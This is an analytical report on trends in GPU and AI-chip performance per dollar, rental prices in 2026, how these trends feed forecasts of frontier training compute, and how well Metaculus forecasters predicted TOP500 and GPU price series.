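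Whether to separate Tensor Cores from ordinary cores depends partly on the purpose. Separating them, as Epoch AI does, suits forecasting better because a trend that includes the one-off jump from Tensor Cores exaggerates future growth. But the two types of core compete for space on the same chip, and Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a designer can trade some of one for more of the other.

Recent chips support their argument. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, FP32 speed on ordinary cores was 67 teraFLOP/s for the H100 (2022), 62 for the B200 (2024) and 80 for the B300 (2025), a Blackwell Ultra chip like the GB300. Over the same period, FP16 speed on Tensor Cores rose from 990 to 2,500 teraFLOP/s. A forecaster who tracked only FP32 speed on ordinary cores would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

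Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar criticism of the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors, who used FP32 speeds for every class of GPU, from laptop chips to data-centre chips, and left out Tensor Cores. Baily and his co-authors found that the price of a teraFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year, which is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in performance per dollar (1 / 0.76 = 1.32). However, they also report that speed grew by 23% a year and price fell by 1%, which together imply a rise of only 24%. The 32% rise is almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues' own FP32 rate, but the 24% rise is well below it.

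### Huang's law

Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years is about speed, not price. He later claimed a faster rate, saying at a trade show in 2024 that AI computing on an Nvidia GPU had improved 1,000-fold in eight years, a doubling time of 0.8 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this claim rests on only five GPUs and compares different number formats. The first is the P100 of 2016, which runs at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16. The last is the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. The roughly 1,000-fold gain breaks down as follows:

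- Sparsity doubles the advertised speed.
- Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles it again, and going from 8 to 4 bits doubles it once more.
- The remaining factor is 20,000 / (19 × 2 × 2 × 2), or about 130.

FP16 speed without sparsity grew about 130-fold, doubling every 1.1 years. This happens to match Huang's original claim, but it includes the gain from Tensor Cores, which arrived in 2017. Neither version accounts for the large rise in prices.

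Huang's law describes real gains for a developer who moved from FP16 to FP4 over those years and could use sparsity. Extrapolating it requires assuming that number formats can keep getting shorter.

### One-off and lasting gains

Epoch AI's 2023 study measured how much faster AI chips run with shorter number formats and matrix units such as Tensor Cores than with FP32 on ordinary cores.

| Format on matrix units | Average gain over the chip's own FP32 speed |
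|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× |
| FP16 | 8× |
| 8-bit integers | 13× |
| 4-bit integers | 18× |

FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. The averages come from few chips, and newer chips gain more. For example, an H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32.

Developers who already use Tensor Cores and FP16 can gain more speed by moving to 8 and then 4 bits, but after that they can halve the number of bits only twice more, to 2 and then 1. If each of those last two halvings doubled the speed, together they would give a fourfold gain, equal to about four years of growth at 41% a year. The real gain would probably be smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that using fewer bits reduces accuracy and that converting numbers to very short formats takes extra computation.

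Nvidia has made GPUs faster by using larger packages, another gain that is hard to repeat. The B200 combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, because each is about as big as current factories can make. Its FP16 speed is 2.3 times that of the single-die H100, but its speed per die is only about 14% higher. Adding a second die doesn't necessarily make each FLOP/s much cheaper, because the manufacturer has to pay for both.

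A rough estimate of lasting progress comes from comparing chips that all have Tensor Cores, in the same format. From the V100 to the GB300, FP16 speed grew by about 44% a year. If the launch prices of top chips rose over this period at the 22.7% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 2007–2025, then:

growth in speed per dollar ≈ 1.44 / 1.227 ≈ 1.17

That is 17% a year before adjusting for inflation, or a doubling every 4.3 years. The calculation applies an average price trend to a shorter period, and the price rise includes Nvidia's growing profits as well as its costs, so it could understate technical progress considerably. But it suggests that much of the past growth in performance per dollar came from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

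Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, and expect diminishing returns from shorter formats and from combining several dies. But designers have found a new source of large gains several times since 2016, and another is possible. The 31–33% growth found for FP32 is a reasonable central estimate for the next few years, though actual growth could be well above or below it.

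### Memory bandwidth and FP64

Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, as it did between the P100 and the GB300. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, so the number of operations a chip must perform on each byte to run at full speed doubled about every 2.5 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Epoch AI's 2023 study found a similar gap, with memory bandwidth doubling about every 4 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3.

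Nvidia narrowed the gap for a while by adopting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor. Its first data-centre GPU with HBM, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier model. HBM is expensive, though, and it did little to speed up growth in bandwidth per dollar. Over ten years, the trends for all Nvidia data-centre GPUs give these results:

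| Per dollar | Growth a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 40.8% | 31× |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 2.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 2.1× |

Shorter number formats ease the problem, because a chip can read twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. If developers run out of shorter formats, they will lose this source of growth in both arithmetic speed and effective bandwidth.

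Theoretical speed can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents depends more on moving data than training does. The result suggests that recent systems have improved at running agents in ways that FLOP/s does not measure.

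Double-precision (FP64) arithmetic has fared worst. Among Nvidia's top GPUs, FP64 speed peaked at 67 teraFLOP/s with a version of the H100 and then fell. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia reused the space for lower-precision circuits. Their 40% growth rate for chips with many FP64 cores excludes the B300, which no longer has enough of them to qualify, so the rate does not reflect the latest and largest drop.

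The loss of FP64 performance is a business decision, not a technical limit, since AMD's best GPU of 2025 was about 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's. Supercomputer centres can still buy chips with fast FP64, but the best-selling AI chips no longer include it. This may slow the growth of the TOP500 total even while AI hardware continues to improve.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series ends in 2025, and no comparable figure exists for 2026. The available evidence is mostly about rental prices, which rose sharply.

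Rising memory prices were one cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory chip were heading for about four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised the prices of AI servers by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled purchases, which reduced the supply of GPUs for rent just as demand from AI agents and video generation was growing.

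Black-market purchase prices in China rose too. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites reports that export-restricted chips more than doubled in price there in the first half of the year. But those prices depend heavily on smuggling and enforcement, so they are weak evidence of what large buyers elsewhere paid.

Several sources track GPU rental prices. SemiAnalysis surveys the market for one-year contracts, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz tracked short-term prices using an index from the data firm Ornn. Digital Citizen reported approximate rates over a longer period, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the list prices of the cloud company Nebius.

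| Type of price | GPU | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Short-term, Ornn index | B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) |
| Approximate market rate | H100 | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Approaching $3 (summer 2026) |
| Approximate market rate | B200 | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (summer 2026) |
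| Nebius list price | H100 | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) |
| Nebius list price | B200 | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) |

Prices from different sources are not comparable, so only changes within a single series are informative. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions but $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52, more than Nebius's list price.

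The increase was uneven. According to a Russian report on the Ornn data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), most rental prices fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. One-year contract prices were already rising in the first quarter, perhaps because customers wanted to secure supply before short-term prices rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by October, Ornn's prices had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January.

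Older chips normally become cheaper to rent when better ones arrive. If a new chip does twice as much work per dollar, the owner of an old one has to cut its rental price by about half to compete. Yet some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, although SemiAnalysis reports that most people in the market had expected H100 prices to fall as Blackwell chips spread.

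Only the oldest GPUs followed the usual pattern of falling rental prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that their median advertised price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that rise may reflect more expensive models joining the group.

For renters, the trend in performance per dollar reversed in 2026. The H100's price rose 35%, so the same money bought 26% less computing time. Switching to a newer chip did not make up for the increase. The B200 has 2.27 times the H100's FP16 speed, but a Nebius customer who moved from an H100 in September to a B200 in October paid 2.21 times as much per hour, and so got only 3% more FP16 speed per dollar.

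These prices reflect scarcity and could fall quickly if supply catches up. SemiAnalysis thought prices were more likely to keep rising, but it sells market data and helps arrange GPU rentals, so it has an interest in an active market. Investors were more doubtful, and shares of several GPU cloud companies were near their six- to twelve-month lows at the time of its analysis.

For companies that buy their own chips, more expensive servers reduce performance per dollar. But a shift in spending towards Google's cheaper TPUs could raise the sales-weighted average even in a year when Nvidia's customers paid more. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

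## How the trends become forecasts of training compute

GPU performance per dollar helps forecasters estimate training compute from a budget, and the TOP500 total seems to help them estimate it from existing machines. Either way, they also have to assume how much a developer will spend, or how much of its hardware it will use for a single model. These assumptions usually affect the forecast more than either series does.

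### Two routes

The budget route multiplies the money spent on a training run by the computation that a dollar buys:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The capacity route starts from the combined theoretical speed of a group of machines:

training compute = total speed × share given to the run × utilisation × time

For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If one run had the whole site for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, it could perform:

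1.5 × 10²¹ × 1 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Developers rarely devote so much computing power to one run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. If a run used 10% of Colossus 2, the figure for that machine would fall to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The share of compute used for the final training run can also fall while a developer's hardware grows. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A model's final training run does not include the experiments that led up to it.

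### From FLOP/s per dollar to FLOP per dollar

Price-performance series give a speed per dollar, but the budget route needs an amount of computation per dollar. To convert one into the other, a forecaster has to assume how long a chip will work and at what utilisation. Take an H100 that costs $26,000, has a theoretical FP16 speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation for four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds:

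10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP over the chip's life

5 × 10²² / 26,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

This counts only the chip, and the rest of the server adds about 38% to the price. At 700 watts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity adds roughly $2,000. The total is about $38,000, which gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, excluding buildings, cooling and staff. Replacing the chip after three years would lower the result by a quarter, as would 30% utilisation instead of 40%.

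Renting an H100 at $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than a third of the figure for the bare chip. A forecaster who combines a starting level based on rental prices with the budget of a company that owns its chips will therefore underestimate training compute about threefold.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the two routes fit together. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times estimate that the model took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These were Grace Blackwell chips, which run at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16. At 40% utilisation:

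100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ FLOP/s

10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

With 8-bit arithmetic the run would take about half as long. Both lengths are plausible, so the two reports are consistent with each other.

At an assumed $40,000 each, 100,000 of these chips cost $4 billion. A 116-day run uses 8% of their four-year life, so its share of the chip cost is about $320 million. Either figure can appear as "the cost of training". The smaller one belongs in the budget formula, but the developer needs access to all 100,000 chips before the run can start.

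### The TOP500 total as a ceiling

One might expect the 500 machines on the TOP500 list, all working on one model for 100 days, to set an upper limit on training compute. With the November 2026 total, the limit would be:

19.57 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FP64 operations

This calculation needs no utilisation factor because the TOP500 list reports measured speeds. The largest known training runs exceeded this supposed ceiling some time ago.

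| TOP500 edition | 100-day ceiling (FLOP) | Large training run of about that time (FLOP) | Run ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, on the order of 10²³ | about 1% |
| November 2022 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 50% |
| November 2025 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 4× |
| November 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ | about 6× |

At their HPL speeds, all 500 machines would need about 590 days to perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training run.

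Estimates of training compute are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their precision. Even if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 were three times too high, the run would have matched the November 2026 ceiling. The range is wider for many other models. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

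The ceiling fails because it counts FP64 operations and leaves out most AI hardware. If every machine gained as much from lower precision as El Capitan does on the HPL-MxP benchmark (9.2-fold), the ceiling would rise to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. But Colossus 2 alone could perform three times that many operations in the same 100 days.

A forecaster also can't correct the ceiling by multiplying it by a fixed factor. Since 2020 the TOP500 total has grown about 1.4-fold a year and the training compute of leading language models about fivefold, so the ratio of training compute to the TOP500 total has grown about 3.5-fold a year. A correction that was accurate one year would be off by a factor of about 12 two years later.

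### Forecasts that used these inputs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a long report that used the budget route to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy profoundly. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of the human brain. This part of the report gave it its usual name, "biological anchors". Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford that much compute:

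affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

For 2025 the report assumed spending of $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Performance per dollar would then double every 2.5 years. Spending would grow quickly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, then grow only as fast as that economy. The report separately forecast how algorithmic progress would lower the compute required over time.

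In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The original estimate used the V100 chip, although the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. It also used public rental prices, while large companies paid two to three times less. Finally, it assumed utilisation of a third, when about half had become achievable. None of these changes involved the doubling time. Taking the middle of each range, they multiply to about 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, which accounts for almost the whole increase.

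The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced more cautious inputs. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their median forecasts with Cotra's assumptions.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
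| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run at the start | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Resulting growth in affordable compute | 74% a year | 29% a year |

The 4.1-year halving time comes from the superforecasters' price forecasts for 2024 and 2050. It implies that a dollar would buy about 80 times as much computation in 2050 as in 2024. The 90% range for the halving time runs from 2.6 years, which implies a roughly 1,000-fold gain, to 7.5 years, which implies an 11-fold gain.

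Part of the disagreement arose because the forecasts answered different questions. The tournament asked for the lowest retail price of a given speed on a widely used processor. Cotra was interested in what a large AI company would pay and counted one-off improvements specific to AI, such as a possible twofold gain from 8-bit arithmetic and a threefold gain from more efficient communication between parts of a chip. The longer-term disagreement was mostly about whether new technologies, such as optical computing, would make computation much cheaper. Some XPT teams expected physical limits or a war over Taiwan to slow the fall in prices. Cotra had not consulted any hardware specialists and thought the price forecasts were the most likely to contain mistakes that more research would reveal.

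Affordable compute grows 256-fold over ten years at Cotra's growth rates, but only 12-fold at the XPT's. Different assumptions about prices account for a factor of about 3 in this gap, and different assumptions about spending for a factor of about 7. When Hadshar put the XPT's median inputs into Cotra's model, the probability that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and spending had the largest effect of any input.

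A second comparison used the Direct Approach, a model Epoch AI released in 2023. It estimates the required compute from scaling laws (measured relations between training compute and a model's errors) instead of biology. In Epoch AI's default inputs, spending on the largest training run grows by 34–91% a year, compared with 6–11% in the superforecasters' answers. Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' inputs for spending and algorithmic progress moved the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065. Growth in spending again explained more of the difference than any other input.

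More recent forecasts tend to start from total computing capacity. The compute forecast published with the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 multiplied annual growth of about 1.35-fold in chip performance by 1.65-fold in chip production, giving about 2.2-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing power. It projected even faster growth for the leading developers, on the assumption that their share of the total would rise.

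Epoch AI estimated training compute in 2030 from physical limits such as electricity. Companies were already discussing data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts. A training run of two to nine months on such a campus could use 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. A simple extrapolation from GPT-6 Astra, with compute growing fivefold a year for four years, gives about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice the top of that range.

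Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the leading AI supercomputer to 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in June 2030. The resulting forecast of training compute depends on how much of the machine one run uses. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, a run could perform 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the whole machine, or 7 × 10²⁷ with a tenth of it.

### How much the doubling time matters

Published doubling times for performance per dollar give very different results over a decade.

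| Doubling time (years) | Source | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, 2023–2025 | 54× |
| 2.07 | Epoch AI's 2022 study, GPUs used in machine learning | 28× |
| 2.5 | Cotra | 16× |
| 2.95 | Epoch AI's 2022 study, best value in each month | 10× |
| 4.1 | XPT median | 5× |
| 4.4 | AI Impacts' 2019 estimate for FP32 | 5× |
| 7.5 | Slow end of the XPT range | 2.5× |

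Doubling times of 2.07 and 4.4 years give ten-year gains that differ by a factor of about six. The effect on a forecast date depends on what else is growing. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 1.1 years to grow sixfold, so choosing the wrong doubling time would shift the date by only about that much.

If spending is flat and performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same sixfold growth takes more than six years. Performance per dollar therefore needs the most careful estimate in forecasts that assume spending will level off, which include nearly all forecasts that reach far beyond 2030.

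### What has driven the growth so far

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The budget route multiplies growth in cost by growth in performance per dollar, which gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute.

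Growth factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms. Epoch AI used this method to split growth since 2018 among the number of chips, the length of runs and the speed of each chip.

| Route | Factor | Growth a year | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Spending | 3.5× | 76% |
| Budget | Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 24% |
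| Capacity | Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Capacity | Length of the run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Capacity | Speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The three capacity factors multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because it knows the chip count for some models and the training duration for others. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

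Chips have also become more expensive. If prices rose 15% a year, as they did for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, speed per dollar grew only 1.41 / 1.15 = 1.23-fold a year, which would explain 16% of the growth in training compute instead of 27%. On the budget side, replacing 1.49 with Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 30% a year also gives about 16%. Price-performance therefore seems to explain between a sixth and a quarter of the growth.

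If training compute grows fivefold each year, it increases by a factor of about 3,000 in five years. Performance per dollar grows by a factor of only 4 to 7 over the same period, so a developer with a flat budget could train a model with several times as much compute as before.

The overall growth rate is uncertain. When Epoch AI fitted the long-run trend, it excluded two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than other models of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Growth may also have slowed recently. Training compute grew about 50-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, or roughly threefold a year. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may have carried out larger, undisclosed runs. But if threefold is the right rate, price-performance accounts for 24–36%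 of the growth.

### Limits on time and power

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, and they will probably be the first source of that growth to end. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A run of length L performs more operations the longer it lasts, but it has to begin earlier, with older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With Epoch AI's estimates of threefold annual algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold growth in hardware price-performance:

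g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

L = 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's median estimate of the limit on training run length is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. Since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and on this trend they would reach the limit around 2027. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4) unless developers added chips faster. GPT-6 Astra's run lasted roughly 116 days or less, so it was probably still well below the limit.

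Electricity limits how many chips a developer can run at one site. If the leading AI supercomputer's power needs keep doubling every year, they will reach 9 GW by June 2030, the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, ahead of chip supply. The supercomputer would need about 2 million chips, between 1% and 27% of the annual production they project for 2030.

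If a site's power supply stopped growing, more efficient chips would still raise its speed by about 34% a year. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

The capacity route has a practical advantage for the next year or two. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will matter in 2028 are already planned or under construction. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, or 4 × 10²⁸ over nine months, which is already within Epoch AI's range for 2030. However, this assumes that one developer uses the whole site to train one model.

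### What happens if spending slows

Investment was still growing fast in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies were increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, which makes further increases in spending easier to finance.

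The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about 2.5 years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

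Even if performance per dollar rose 49% a year, quadrupling the total every year would require spending to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.49 = 2.7 a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of the current output of the United States. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

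Slower growth in spending would greatly slow the growth of training compute. The table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and shows the largest training run in 2030 under three assumptions about spending.

| Spending on the largest run | Performance per dollar grows 30% a year | Performance per dollar grows 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Grows 70% a year | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
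| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result varies by a factor of about 150 down each column but by less than a factor of two across each row. Only the middle row falls within Epoch AI's physical range for 2030.

The bottom row would require $600 billion of chips for a run as long as GPT-6 Astra's, or about $250 billion if the run lasted nine months. GPT-6 Astra used $4 billion of chips. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate that the leading machine in 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building and its power equipment. They consider the hardware cost compatible with companies' announced plans. Growth of 70% a year seems a safer assumption than 3.5-fold, because capital expenditure already takes up most of the cloud companies' operating profits.

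Training compute would keep growing for a while even if spending on chips stayed flat. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year adds to its stock until the old ones wear out, and it can give a larger share of that stock to one training run.

Spending and performance per dollar also affect each other, so a forecaster shouldn't vary them independently. Rising demand helped push H100 rental prices up 35% in 2026, so a developer that tripled its rental budget got only 2.2 times as many GPU-hours. A fall in demand could lower prices. Nvidia's gross margin is at least 75%, so it could halve its prices and still keep a margin of 50%. A slump in investment might therefore bring a one-off doubling in performance per dollar, but if spending would otherwise have grown 3.5-fold a year, the lost investment would cancel that gain in less than a year.

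## How well forecasters predicted the two series

Forecasts of training compute usually treat both series as smooth curves. Between December 2020 and April 2021, Metaculus ran a tournament in which forecasters predicted the values of both series on particular dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with the outcomes.

### The tournament

The organisers wanted a large set of AI forecasts over many time spans, partly to train models that combine individual forecasts well. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reports a prize pool of $50,000, of which $43,500 went to the best forecasters and $6,500 to essays on the long-term future of AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting machine learning, and $121,124 for Hypermind, another forecasting company, to work with Metaculus on the tournament. Open Philanthropy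 lists the tournament's themes as hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial impact.

There were three rounds of about 30 questions each, with horizons of roughly 6, 12 and 24 months, though some questions had much longer ones. Most questions asked for a number. Participants spread their probability over a range that Metaculus had set, and could assign some to values outside it.

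Metaculus designed the scoring to reward participants for reporting their true beliefs. They also earned points for beating the crowd. Being right early helped too, because the score was averaged over the time a question was open. Metaculus had the final say on every outcome. The TOP500 outcome was the total in the relevant edition of the list. The GPU outcome was the best available card's G3D Mark (a graphics score) per dollar, which PassMark calculates from the lowest current shop price.

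Participants had to answer every question in a round to qualify for a prize. But Metaculus did not score questions that resolved after the judging, usually those about dates more than two years ahead, so participants had little reason to spend time on them.

### The TOP500 total

Metaculus combines individual answers into a community prediction and its own aggregate, the Metaculus prediction. Prieto used the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed. The middle 50% of a forecast is the range between its 25th and 75th percentiles.

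| TOP500 edition | Median forecast (exaFLOP/s) | Middle 50% | Outcome | Median too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.87–3.99 | 2.80 | 13% |
| November 2021 | 3.95 | 3.47–4.47 | 3.04 | 30% |
| November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.72–6.17 | 4.86 | 11% |

One copy of the question on Metaculus gives outcomes of 2 for the first date and 7.82 for the third, but another copy gives 2.8 and 4.86. The TOP500 lists for June 2021 and November 2022 confirm the second pair of figures.

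All three medians were too high, and two of the outcomes fell below the middle 50%. The latest edition available to participants, from November 2020, totaled 2.43 exaFLOP/s. Their median for November 2021 therefore implied 63% growth in a year, but the total grew by 25%.

A simple extrapolation would have done better. From June 2013, when growth slowed, to November 2020, the total grew 38% a year. Extending that rate from 2.43 gives:

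- 2.93 for June 2021, 5% too high
- 3.35 for November 2021, 10% too high
- 4.63 for November 2022, 5% too low

Participants may have expected the first machine above 1 exaFLOP/s to arrive sooner than it did. That machine, Frontier, joined the list in 2022 at 1.10 exaFLOP/s, and its timing greatly affected how accurate the forecasts were. The worst of the three forecasts was for November 2021. If Frontier had been in that edition, the total would have been about 4.14 exaFLOP/s, slightly above the median forecast of 3.95. The best forecast was for November 2022, but without Frontier that total would have been about 3.76 exaFLOP/s, far below the middle 50% of forecasts.

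In a separate question, participants forecast the speed of the No. 1 machine in November 2022. Their median was 1.28 exaFLOP/s, with a middle 50% of 1.02–1.49, and they were right that a machine faster than 1 exaFLOP/s would be on the list by then. They also forecast the United States' share of the total well. The median was 30.3% for June 2021, when the outcome was 30.6%, and 38.6% for November 2022, when the outcome was 43.7%.

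### The GPU price spike

The GPU forecasts were much further out.

| Date | Median forecast (G3D Mark per dollar) | Middle 50% | Outcome | Median too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 62.9 | 60.9–65.9 | 40.8 | 54% |
| 14 January 2022 | 68.8 | 63.7–73.8 | 23.2 | 197% |

The narrow ranges were a bigger mistake than the medians. For June 2021, participants put half of their probability within about 5% of the median, although the question depended on shop prices four months later. Metaculus shows that the community put 0.3% of its probability below the question's range of 35 to 95 and 1.4% above it. The outcome fell within that range, but where the forecast had almost no probability.

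Metaculus records the January 2022 outcome only as "below lower bound", meaning below 40. The community had given a result that low a 2% chance. The more exact figure of 23.2 comes from the data behind Prieto's analysis and is plausible, since PassMark had listed the RTX 3060 Ti at 21.98 points per dollar seven weeks earlier.

Prieto attributes the misses to a surge in prices after the pandemic began, and believes supply-chain disruption and cryptocurrency mining caused the surge. Miners used gaming cards to earn cryptocurrency, so they competed with gamers for a limited supply. The January forecast would have been correct if the same cards had sold for about a third of their actual prices.

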